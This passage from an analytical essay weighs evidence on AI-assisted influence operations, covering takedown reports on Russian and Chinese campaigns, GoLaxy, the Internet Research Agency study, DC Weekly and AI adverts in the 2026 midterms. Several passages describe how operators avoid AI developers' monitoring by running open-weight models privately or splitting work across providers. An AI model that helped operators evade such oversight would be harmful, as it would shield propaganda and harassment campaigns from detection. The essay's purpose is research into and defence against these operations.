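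If Linvill is right, good content can reach an audience even when no reader shares it. Fluent English helped the operators convince at most a few dozen editors, who supplied the audience. A model that wrote better pitches would then expose more people to its articles, even if the articles had no more effect on each reader.

Other facts point the other way. The publisher in Port St. Joe relied on a trusted intermediary, Daily Kos did no checking, and in the case of No Bell a garbled article got through. Some of the outlets may simply have agreed with criticism of the war. Before they had chatbots, Iranian operators briefly got a false story into Reuters. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI said the Russian and Iranian operations closely resembled complex ones from before generative AI, with some of the work made easier.

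Linvill's claim is plausible, especially for people writing in a second language, but the figure of almost 100 articles counts only the successes, so it cannot show how much of that success was due to AI. A proper test would compare how often editors accepted pitches written with and without a model's help.

### Dark Clark

The other operation OpenAI exposed on 8 October was Russian, and it was the first the company had placed in Category 5. OpenAI called it Dark Clark after "Mia Clark", the invented head of a body called the Social Research Center. In public, the centre studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India.

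The operators used Clark's name to hire, pay and direct unwitting researchers in Latin America, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. The researchers interviewed regional experts and wrote reports, and OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered this the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted in two and a half years.

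The International Burke Institute, which published copied articles, is a contrasting case. It claimed to be a UNICEF partner, but UNICEF denied this. CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* found the institute's infrastructure more notable than its reach.

However, Dark Clark's Category 5 rating owed much to a hoax in Peru and does not seem to have come from the Social Research Center's articles. The operators told their superiors that they had set up an email address in the name of Lima's regional education authority and written to schools. The emails instructed the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the 1930s and 1940s. Many Ukrainians admire Bandera for his part in the struggle for independence, but many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews and sided with the Nazis. Some schools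 held the events and sent back photographs.

The Peruvian outlet *Extra* reported on one such event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI, quoted by KJZZ, said the hoax "both fed on, and fed into" the historical tensions between Ukrainians and Poles.

This hoax needed to deceive only a handful of people at first. Each of them then brought in others whom the operators could not have reached themselves, such as a school's pupils or a newspaper's readers. None of these people had to be convinced by AI-written propaganda. The schools obeyed what looked like an order from their superiors, the journalists covered an event that had really taken place, and the politician reacted to the news.

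Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*, a Ukrainian account of OpenAI's findings, describes how the operators tried similar methods in other countries. In Ecuador, they claimed to have used another forged email address to get schools to hold a ceremony where pupils would swear loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the private military company Blackwater. OpenAI found matching local press reports and a denial from the education ministry. The operators also circulated a faked recording of the Ukrainian consul and a video claiming that Ecuador's government was recruiting young men for the war in Ukraine.

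In Bolivia, they spread a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned of a supply cut and a state of emergency. They released it during anti-government protests in May, and the government formally denied the claims, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian account.

Governments rarely deny stories that nobody has heard, so these official responses are good evidence of reach, but they are poor evidence of persuasion. A denial may limit the damage or spread the claim further. The Polish politician's proposal is the closest thing to a political effect in this case, but he may already have held the same views about Bandera.

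AI-written content played a small part in this. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes OpenAI as saying that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to draft internal reports. They also had it write fake "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, but this was a minority of the work, and the centre's articles were largely written by people. The evidence for the emails to schools and the number of schools that complied comes partly from the operators, who also sought credit they hadn't earned, while the press reports and denials don't depend on their claims.

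Dark Clark's success is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive language models are, and may be better evidence about the operators. They repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology, a Russian organisation that is reportedly the successor to the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who was behind the Internet Research Agency. OpenAI could not determine whether Politology ran Dark Clark. If it did, people with years of practice in older methods got much further than the operators of 2024, and AI was a convenience to them. In May 2024, Nimmo warned in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Shuts Down Influence Networks Using Its Tools in Russia, China* (2024) that operations which fail for years "can suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them".

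### Buying an audience

Date Bait, a scam in OpenAI's February report, shows what can happen when operators pay for distribution. The scammers, very probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write adverts for a dating and escort service called Klub Romantis. They paid social media platforms to show these to Indonesian men, choosing keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". Each advert linked to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where human scammers and automated messages pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers' inputs to ChatGPT suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, but thought the targeted adverts had been a key driver of engagement. The scammers also had a much easier task than changing someone's politics, since they were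 selling romance to men who had clicked on an advert for it.

Taken together, these cases make weak distribution the best explanation for why some posts found an audience and others did not. Fish Food supports it most directly, because one prompt produced both kinds of post. Bogus Bylines and No Bell add that operators could get around the problem by reaching audiences that others had built. MIT Technology Review's *Propagandists are using AI too—and companies need to be open about it* (2024), an article by two researchers of influence operations, reports their teams' finding that language models could write text nearly as persuasive as propaganda from human-written campaigns. If so, poor writing is unlikely to be the main reason AI-assisted accounts went unread.

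The same cases provide little evidence for or against the weak-persuasion explanation of what happens after people see the content. Even the most successful Fish Food tweet had only about one view for every four followers, so it shows no sign of having spread far beyond the account's existing audience. Nobody measured what readers of the Godsin or Iranian articles believed before and after reading them.

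## What takedown reports cannot see

These cases are all operations that somebody caught, and most of the audience figures come from what investigators could find from outside the platforms. The record therefore omits undetected operations and uncounted readers. Most of these gaps make influence operations look weaker than they are, but a few make them look stronger.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

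Most of these gaps appear in one case, OpenAI's account of China's "cyber special operations". In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help with a plan to discredit Takaichi after she criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The operators would spread negative comments about her, accuse her of far-right leanings and attack her position on immigration, partly by emailing Japanese politicians while posing as foreign residents. They would also stir up anger about living costs and American tariffs, and post cheerful comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia.

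At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on a campaign that followed nearly the same outline, without the part about Inner Mongolia. OpenAI inferred from that request that the operators went ahead.

The status report named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which investigators then found in small quantities on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. In November they found a second version in more idiomatic Japanese. One YouTube channel used both versions under copies of the same video. OpenAI's models did not appear to have produced any of this material, so the company had no text in its own records to match against it. If the user had not come back for help with the report, OpenAI would have known only about a rejected plan.

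The near-zero view counts come from posts that were still online when investigators looked. Platforms had reportedly removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts by then, so OpenAI thought its evidence was probably incomplete. The remaining posts may also be atypical, since some may have stayed online because too few people had seen them for anyone to report them.

The user also said that one unit in the wider effort had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3 per cent) had received over 300 shares or comments. An investigator who looked at 100 of the posts at random would have had at most a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰) of seeing any of the successful ones. A real search should do better, because popular posts are easier to find. Still, finding a few posts without views is weak evidence of how well a large operation's best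 posts did. Some of the shares and comments on the successful posts may also have come from the operators' own accounts.

According to the user's documents, one province had 300 operators and others had equivalent teams. One monthly report claimed that the province's teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, open-weight models that anyone can download and run privately. OpenAI could not confirm this. When people run such a model privately, neither OpenAI nor the model's developer can see what they do with it.

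This doesn't mean the Takaichi campaign secretly succeeded. An organisation with that many staff, and probably its own AI models, still got almost no views on the posts that survived. Lack of resources can't explain that, but the removals might, and so might a lack of skill.

### Operators who are harder to catch

OpenAI learnt of the campaign because an official asked its chatbot for help with paperwork. Linvill told KJZZ that Dark Clark's operators also used a chatbot for their internal reports, which "helped get them caught". Takedown reports probably overrepresent operators careless enough to paste internal documents into an American company's chatbot. This makes the weak-operator explanation look stronger than it would in a complete record.

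Operators who run open-weight models leave no prompts for a developer to find. The Jerusalem Post, relaying an investigation by *The New York Times*, reported in 2026 that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used open-source AI to release thousands of autonomous bots on social media. Even operators who use commercial models can split the work between several, as A2Z's operators did when they moved to another company's model. Each developer then sees only part of the operation.

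Developers also choose which cases to publish, which can bias the evidence in the other direction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic described the published cases as "examples of the most notable" and not as typical misuse. The average operation it caught may therefore have achieved less than the ones it wrote about. It is hard to say how much less, because a case can be notable for an unusual technique as well as for a large audience.

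The best-documented example of work outside the developers' view is GoLaxy, a Chinese company that grew out of a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Internal documents brought it to public attention in August 2025, and the Vanderbilt University researchers Goldstein and Benson later made them public in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The company called its main product GoPro, or the Smart Propaganda System. In a discussion published by Lawfare, the researchers described a system that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of individuals and generates personas that are hard to expose as fakes.

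GoLaxy had compiled profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other people, according to Defense One (2025). In 2020 the company reportedly tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in connection with Hong Kong, according to the AI Incident Database's *GoLaxy GoPro*. Goldstein and Benson believe that it ran AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes GoLaxy as one of several for-profit firms that do influence work for the Chinese Communist Party.

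These documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell but much weaker evidence that it worked. NewsDay's *Inside China's surveillance and propaganda industries* lists pitch decks, brochures, sales targets and complaints from disgruntled employees among the nearly 400 pages, and companies can be expected to exaggerate in brochures. Defense One found no public confirmation that the government directly controls the firm. Firstpost, writing about the data on Americans, noted that nobody had yet observed a direct campaign.

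The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) called the GoLaxy findings "only the tip of the iceberg", but it supported this with reports and takedowns that OpenAI, Meta and the research company Graphika had already made public. The GoLaxy case shows that a company can do years of this work before outsiders learn of it, but not whether many people saw the results.

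### Readers whom nobody counted

Platforms remove many of these accounts early, and an estimate of how much influence the operations have at present should take that into account. But an account that lasted three days shows almost nothing about how well its content would have done with an audience. Low reach in the reports therefore reflects the strength of platforms' defences, which can change. The Lawfare discussion covered why detection has become harder since platforms cut the teams responsible for it. Operations may now last longer, and investigators may catch fewer of them.

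An AI developer also has to connect its users' prompts to public posts. OpenAI did this in the Fish Food case by finding posts that exactly matched text its models had written. Exact matching fails if operators rewrite the text, and it cannot find text sent in private messages or closed groups. Some uses never lead to a post. DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. A doctrine has no views to count, and any effect it had would appear in campaigns that contain none of Claude's text.

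Because of these limits, takedown reports understate total reach. They may also overstate the reach of the typical post, because the posts investigators miss are probably the ones hardly anyone saw.

Even when investigators find a post, they usually have only the figures the platform displays. Platforms have much more data on who saw what but don't publish all of it. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company regularly released sets of posts from state-linked accounts, which let outsiders check its findings.

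The missing data could raise the estimates of reach by adding silent readers or lower them by removing bots. Deschide.MD's *Operațiunea Matrioșka și armata de boți a lui Putin*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, describes a Russian operation whose posts often gathered tens or hundreds of thousands of views in their first hour and then abruptly stopped gaining views. Genuine audiences tend to grow along a curve. One video had 35,000 views, although the account that posted it had 35 followers and had previously posted only in Japanese.

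Takedown reports can miss even more when an operation buys advertising. In 2024 Meta acted against an operation that spread anti-Muslim conspiracy theories, and put its spending on Meta's platforms at £900,000. Yeni Şafak's *Israel-linked operation spent millions on anti-Muslim disinformation* reports a later study by Marc Owen Jones and Sohan Dsouza, who estimated that the operation spent £6.12 million between October 2023 and October 2026. The operation used AI-generated videos, among other material, and returned six months after Meta's action. The researchers traced it to entities in Israel but could not conclusively attribute it to the Israeli government.

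Jones and Dsouza's estimate covers more platforms and a longer period than Meta's, so the two do not conflict. They also estimated a total of about 800 million advertising exposures in more than 30 countries. One person can account for many exposures, and an exposure may last a second, but the total is far larger than anything in OpenAI's record. Like the scammers in Cambodia, these operators paid for their audience.

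### What the reporters have to gain

OpenAI and Meta benefit when the public believes that their products did little harm and their defences work. Meta said in May 2024 that operators' use of AI had not affected its ability to disrupt them, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. The claim may have been right, but outsiders could not check it, because only Meta knew which operations it had caught, and Meta itself could not count the ones it had missed.

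A refusal is similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) reports that its models refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. The safeguard worked, but the Takaichi case suggests that people who make such requests may carry on with other tools.

OpenAI also has an opposite interest, because it wants governments to take Chinese operations seriously and to see the company as part of the response. When it published the Takaichi case, its policy newsletter, *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, described "a maturing bureaucratized system" that combined online manipulation with offline coercion. OpenAI rated the Tech and Tariffs campaign in the lowest category but still wrote that it "should raise concerns", and compared it with earlier Chinese operations against rare earths companies. OpenAI also depends on data centres,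 so it suits the company if some of the opposition to them comes from fake Chinese accounts.

Both interests give OpenAI a reason to publish cases in which a dangerous adversary tried and failed, but not a case in which its own model wrote propaganda that changed many minds. This probably affects which operations it reports and how it describes them more than the figures, since anyone can look up a tweet's view count while the tweet is still online.

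There is also some evidence that OpenAI reports honestly. It gave Dark Clark a high rating even though the case was embarrassing. Its known rating error made Stop News look more successful than it was, and the company corrected it. OpenAI's corporate interest is a reason to trust the reports somewhat less, but a weaker one than the absence of operators nobody caught.

### Aims that engagement does not measure

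Likes and shares are a poor measure of success when an operation doesn't need a large audience. According to the user in the Takaichi case, the Chinese teams had over 100 tactics, many of which aimed to silence particular people. The teams claimed to have spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in 2023 that such material was circulating. The teams also claimed to have privately sent terrorist images to the owner of a pro-Taiwan account, and to have posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently in the United States, that his or her public statements were illegal.

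An operation of this kind succeeds if it scares one person into not posting. The user's reports described dissidents who lost followers, became less active or gave up altogether. OpenAI wrote that people should not take these claims lightly, but it could not verify them. The claims deserve the same skepticism as the internal reports of the Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines operators, who exaggerated their success. Three of the targeted accounts, including Teacher Li's, were still active at the end of November 2025.

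Linvill made a similar point about Spamouflage, telling the Associated Press (*Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, 2026) that there was "no chance" of it tipping the balance in a real political conversation. He said it had been more effective at suppressing information, because its accounts often harass members of the Chinese diaspora. An analyst who counted only likes would record both the political persuasion and the harassment as failures.

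Other operators want to control what people find when they search, and their accounts don't need likes to do that. The Chinese user claimed that teams had created dozens of accounts resembling that of Hui Bo, a critic of the government, so that anyone looking for him would find the fakes. OpenAI searched X for his name and found several impostors among the top results, while X had restricted his real account. On Bluesky, five accounts that appeared to impersonate him had all been created on one day in December 2024. The teams' stated aim was to take the dissidents' names before the dissidents could use the platform themselves.

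A planted article can work the same way. According to KPBS (2025), the Sneer Review operators generated critical comments about a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party, then used ChatGPT to write an article claiming the game had faced widespread backlash. Few people may read such an article when it appears, but it could mislead someone who searches for the game a year later.

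Low engagement is not a failure for operators who mainly want to look busy to their superiors. It shows that their operation had little public influence, but not how much the same model could help operators who wanted to influence the public.

The low engagement in the reports therefore understates the harm that influence operations do, especially to dissidents. But it doesn't necessarily understate how persuasive the models are, because fake gravestones and impostor accounts work by intimidating or obstructing people, which depends little on convincing arguments.

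### Could a large operation stay hidden?

Independent researchers also look for influence operations, and because they start from the posts, they don't depend on a developer's records. In October 2026 a new account on X posted two fake videos about a Democratic candidate for the US Senate. Fifteen apparent bots shared the post at once, and about twelve hours later three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos. That video had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours. According to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), several research groups attributed the videos to a Russian operation called Storm-1516 within days. X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones by late the day after the videos appeared.

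Researchers have also tested for hidden networks more directly. After strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, people claimed online that supposed Russian bots promoting Germany's AfD, Britain's Reform UK and Donald Trump's MAGA movement had gone quiet. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity. This is evidence against a huge bot network that depended on those data centres, but not against one run from elsewhere.

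How much the lack of further discoveries should count depends on how likely investigators were to notice an operation if it existed. Call that probability *d*, and call the initial probability that a large hidden operation exists *h*. If nobody has found one, the probability becomes:

h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)]

Suppose the initial probability, *h*, is 0.5. If investigators would notice such an operation 80 per cent of the time, their failure to find one lowers the probability from 50 to about 17 per cent. If they would notice it only 30 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to about 41 per cent.

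These figures are illustrative, but the higher detection rate seems reasonable for an operation that reaches millions of people through public posts on X, where view counts are visible and several research groups watch for familiar patterns of amplification. The lack of many more discoveries like Storm-1516 is therefore fairly strong evidence that few operations of that size are running unnoticed on X.

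The lower rate is more plausible for articles under false names in real publications. Bogus Bylines published such articles for about fifteen months before OpenAI exposed it. The rate may be lower still for private messages, closed groups and slow attempts to befriend a few officials, because outside researchers see almost none of that activity. Researchers who find an operation from its posts may also be unable to tell whether a language model wrote them. Their searches are therefore better at ruling out large operations in general than at showing how much AI contributed to the ones that exist.

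## Independent studies of live operations and elections

Takedown reports also can't show whether similar operations without AI did any better, because they describe operations that used it. The failure of Secondary Infektion, which did not use AI, suggests that operations without it did no better, but this is only one case.

### The Internet Research Agency on Twitter

The best-measured operation from before language models is the Internet Research Agency's campaign around the 2016 US presidential election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) matched Twitter users' opinions to what appeared in their feeds. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American users in April 2016 and again in late October, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers then collected everything that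 the accounts these users followed had posted or shared in the eight months before the election, about 1.2 billion posts, and searched it for posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as state-run.

About 63 per cent of the respondents had at least one Russian post in their feeds, which suggests the campaign could have reached some 32 million Americans on Twitter. But 1 per cent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. The study's totals imply that the other 90 per cent had an average of about ten Russian posts each in their feeds over eight months.

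Even in the last month of the campaign, when the agency was most active, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, and the median respondent's contained none. The average feed also contained 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from politicians.

The agency had partly solved the distribution problem that defeated most operators in OpenAI's reports. By election day, 75 to 80 per cent of exposures came from retweets by ordinary accounts that respondents followed. But these retweets mainly reached people who already agreed with them. Self-described strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

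Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinion on eight policy issues, in how far apart people thought the candidates were, or in voting. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Modest effects are still possible, because that limit is well above the effect on opinion of about 0.01 standard deviations that they cite for television adverts.

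The study's model associated the exposure with a 0.18-point fall in support for Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from a 1.15-point fall to a 0.78-point rise. About 21 per cent of American adults used Twitter, so a 0.78-point rise among its users would add roughly 0.16 points across the whole electorate, assuming they voted at the same rate as everyone else. That is less than Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin.

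The researchers knew which posts appeared in people's feeds but not which ones they read. They could not assign exposure at random, so people who saw many Russian posts may have differed from the others in ways that affected their opinions. Most of the heavily exposed respondents already supported Trump, so the study provides little evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters. It also leaves out Facebook, Instagram and the hacked Democratic emails. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked and so damaging trust in the election.

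The operation reached Category Six on the Breakout Scale in the same year. Its Twitter posts still made up a small part of what most people saw, and the study detected no change in opinion among people who saw more of them. Low exposure among persuadable voters was therefore normal before operators had language models. The lack of a detectable change in opinion is also some evidence for the weak-persuasion explanation, at least for short posts in a crowded feed.

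### A propaganda site before and after AI

At its height, the Internet Research Agency used a team of 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A language model ought to reduce the labor required, and researchers were able to study the effects at one Russian-linked website where it did.

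DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists and a professional template. It was part of an operation that planted false stories about Ukraine, including one that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Members of the US Congress and tens of thousands of social media users repeated that story. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected nearly everything the site had published before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023.

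Until September 2023, the site copied its articles from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, the Russian state broadcaster, usually changing little except the name of the source. On 20 September, its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. They revealed this by publishing some of the model's notes. One note described the article as favouring Republicans and Trump "while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". Another included an importance score of 75 for a Fox News article, so the operators were probably also using the model to choose stories.

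Wack and colleagues compared 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI. (Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and the researchers left that slump out so as not to exaggerate the gain.)

They also wanted to know whether the site covered a wider range of subjects. A statistical model estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and they summarised the mixture by its entropy:

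H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as an article spreads more evenly across topics. The average rose by just over half, from 0.29 to 0.45, although Wack and colleagues call the new figure almost twice the old one. The increase is weak evidence that the site as a whole became more varied, because the average measures how mixed each article is. A site that published 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would still score zero.

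Its choice of sources and subjects did change. Articles scored higher for mentions of guns, crime and international news, and the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The researchers could not tell whether the operators intended this mix or got it by accident when they changed their method.

To test persuasiveness, the researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults recruited online. They analysed answers from 880 people, who said how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in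 both periods.

The survey shows that the operators could publish far more without their articles becoming noticeably less convincing, but not that AI made the articles more convincing. In both periods, the site recycled other outlets' journalism, and the model only changed the wording and slant. Participants also read the articles at the researchers' request and answered immediately afterward.

The increase in output is harder to attribute to AI. The operators changed their sources when they changed their tools, and Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes at the same time, such as new staff or a bigger budget. The study also did not measure how many people visited the site, so it cannot show whether publishing 2.4 times as many articles brought in more readers.

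DC Weekly's AI-written articles were probably there to make the site look like a working newsroom. The stories that spread widely were carefully invented, like the one about the yachts. The site's operators were as careless as those in OpenAI's first report, who also published a model's notes by mistake, yet members of Congress repeated one of DC Weekly's stories. So carelessness alone did not keep an operation small if it had a good story and a way to spread it.

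### The elections of 2024

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), in Britain, looked for viral cases of AI-generated fakes in the 2024 elections, which many people had expected such fakes to disrupt. They found 16 in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. They saw no evidence that these had meaningfully affected the results, and came to a similar conclusion about the American presidential election, though they warned that they had too little data to be sure. They were more worried about harm to the people in the fakes and voters losing confidence in genuine material.

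In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Some Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI-generated newsreaders to avoid government reprisals. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI, using an actor or ordinary editing software. In their view, misinformation spreads because people want to hear it, so increasing the supply makes little difference.

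Kapoor and Narayanan's argument fits the Russian-troll hoax of June 2024, which spread because it suited its audience. It also suggests why AI would not help most operators, since it lowers production costs that were already low. But their 78 known cases are not a random sample, and they studied what the fakes were for, not how they affected the people who saw them. Costs have also fallen since their study. A campaign advert maker said that a scene that once cost $2 million to film could now be generated for about $200,000, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

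American intelligence agencies had information that academics did not. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) cites unnamed sources who knew the contents of a classified assessment. The assessment concluded that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, with Russia's the most significant, but found no evidence that any of them had successfully interfered. The public could not see how the agencies defined success. Intelligence agencies are good at finding out who ran a campaign, but they have no special way of measuring whether it changed anyone's vote.

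### Foreign operations in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won a landslide in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters but that their efforts appeared minimal overall, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The expected surge around election day did not come. Russian campaigns against Democrats "gained little traction", according to a *New York Times* summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Tried to Undermine the Nation’s Elections. It Didn’t Work*, though the Kremlin may have been more interested in France's elections the following spring.

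Independent researchers mostly found the same pattern as the takedown reports. Graphika studied three groups of China-linked accounts on X and found that most of the attention to them came from within their own circles. The Associated Press reported that one account in the wider Spamouflage network had more than 200,000 followers, but it presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture, so its followers presumably had not come for American politics. Graphika could not tell whether the operators had hijacked the account or acquired it from its owner.

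Doppelganger, one of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, was still running in early October, when the security company Alethea found it using more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts on X, which more than 1,000 bots amplified. It targeted the United States, Israel and the upcoming French elections. Steinfeld's *Welche Rolle spielen Desinformationen vor den US-Midterms?* reports that its posts suggested Democrats had turned away from Israel. X announced in mid-October that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts linked to suspected Russian, Iranian and Chinese campaigns.

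Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, examined about 274,000 posts and 168,000 accounts on four platforms between 31 August and 19 October, covering six races in five states. It classified about 19,300 accounts as fake or coordinated and found signs of inauthentic activity in roughly one post in nine. In Georgia, bots wrote a quarter of the replies to the candidates for governor. Yet on X, real users accounted for 99.8 per cent of views, according to UA.News' *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states* (2026).

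If one post in nine on X was fake, as on the four platforms together, the average fake post had about a sixtieth as many views as the average genuine one:

(0.002 / 0.111) / (0.998 / 0.889) ≈ 0.016

This is the clearest measurement of weak distribution in any of the election studies, because it compares fake and real posts about the same races in the same weeks. However, Cyabra identifies fake accounts with its own AI tools, and any it missed would count as real users. It did not establish who ran the networks, whether they used language models or whether they changed any votes. Real people ran some of the fake profiles. A candidate who reads fake replies to her own posts may also get a false impression of what voters think, even if few voters read them, and view counts don't measure that effect.

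In 2026, the agencies and researchers were looking for these operations after the American government had cut back its work on foreign influence, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* notes. In September, officials said they would release no more public warnings before the vote, whereas in 2024 they had sometimes issued more than one a week. The lack of reported successes in 2026 is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that none occurred than it would have been in 2024.

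### Adverts that paid for their audience

In the midterms, campaigns and their supporters also spent more than $187 million on adverts that AI had generated or altered. Distribution was not a problem for these adverts, which reached voters on television and online. They were not influence operations, because their sponsors mostly acted openly.

By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-generated political adverts, with about $20 million behind them. By early September it had found 164, with just under $80 million behind them (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026), and by the last weekend before the election there were close to 300. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put total spending at more than 3,000 times the amount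 for the 2024 elections. The Wesleyan researchers looked for disclaimers, news reports and visible signs of AI, so they certainly missed some adverts.

The AI adverts probably accounted for less than 5 per cent of all spending on political adverts in the campaign. Total spending had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026). Senate races alone added nearly $1 billion between early September and 11 October, according to its *2026 Elections* (2026).

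More than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In Michigan, Mike Rogers lost to the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed after running an advert that showed El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians hiding inside a Trojan horse marked "definitely not communism". In Texas, Ken Paxton lost to James Talarico after Paxton's campaign showed a fake Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon.

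Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, said in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) that such adverts may have failed because they were often absurd. A Texan voter recalled that the ones he saw seemed clearly fake, but not what was in them. Voters' disapproval of deepfakes may be another reason. In a survey by the AAPC Foundation, which belongs to the political consultants' trade association, 95 per cent of respondents thought it unacceptable to fake a video of an opponent saying something they had not said, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026).

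These are opinions about why the adverts failed, but nobody had measured whether they did. An advert can gain votes for a candidate who still loses. Eady and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of campaign adverts whose best estimate of their effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero. If the AI adverts had an effect that large, it would have changed the result only in very close races and gone unnoticed in a landslide. The sponsors' opponents were also advertising heavily, so the results reflect both sides' efforts.

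An election win is no better evidence of an advert's effect than a loss. Paxton won his primary against Senator John Cornyn after an advert supporting him showed a fake Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and nobody can tell whether the advert helped him. Many polls predicted the Democratic victory, but this doesn't show that the adverts made no difference, because polls taken while they were running would already have reflected any effect.

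The result is evidence against very large effects. If AI-made adverts moved voters by ten points, spending on this scale should have produced some obvious Republican successes against the national trend, and none of the strategists NHPR interviewed pointed to one. The result also shows that buying an audience does not guarantee a big change in opinion, although one might expect it to if weak distribution alone explained why influence operations have had little effect.

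But the adverts provide little evidence of how persuasive a language model can be. Campaign staff mostly used AI to make pictures and video for messages they could have delivered with an actor or a cartoon. AI cut production costs, but the average advert still had about $620,000 of spending behind it. A centre at New York University suggested that such adverts were more useful for mobilising supporters or raising money than for winning people over. If so, changes in vote choice would be the wrong thing to measure. Unlike the chatbots in persuasion experiments, the adverts could not answer a voter's objections.

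### Chatbots that repeat planted claims

Chatbots already have an audience that comes to them with questions. Only 1 per cent of respondents to the AAPC Foundation's survey called AI their most credible source of election information. But one in five planned to use it to research a contest on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026). Consultants on both sides now track what chatbots tell people about candidates.

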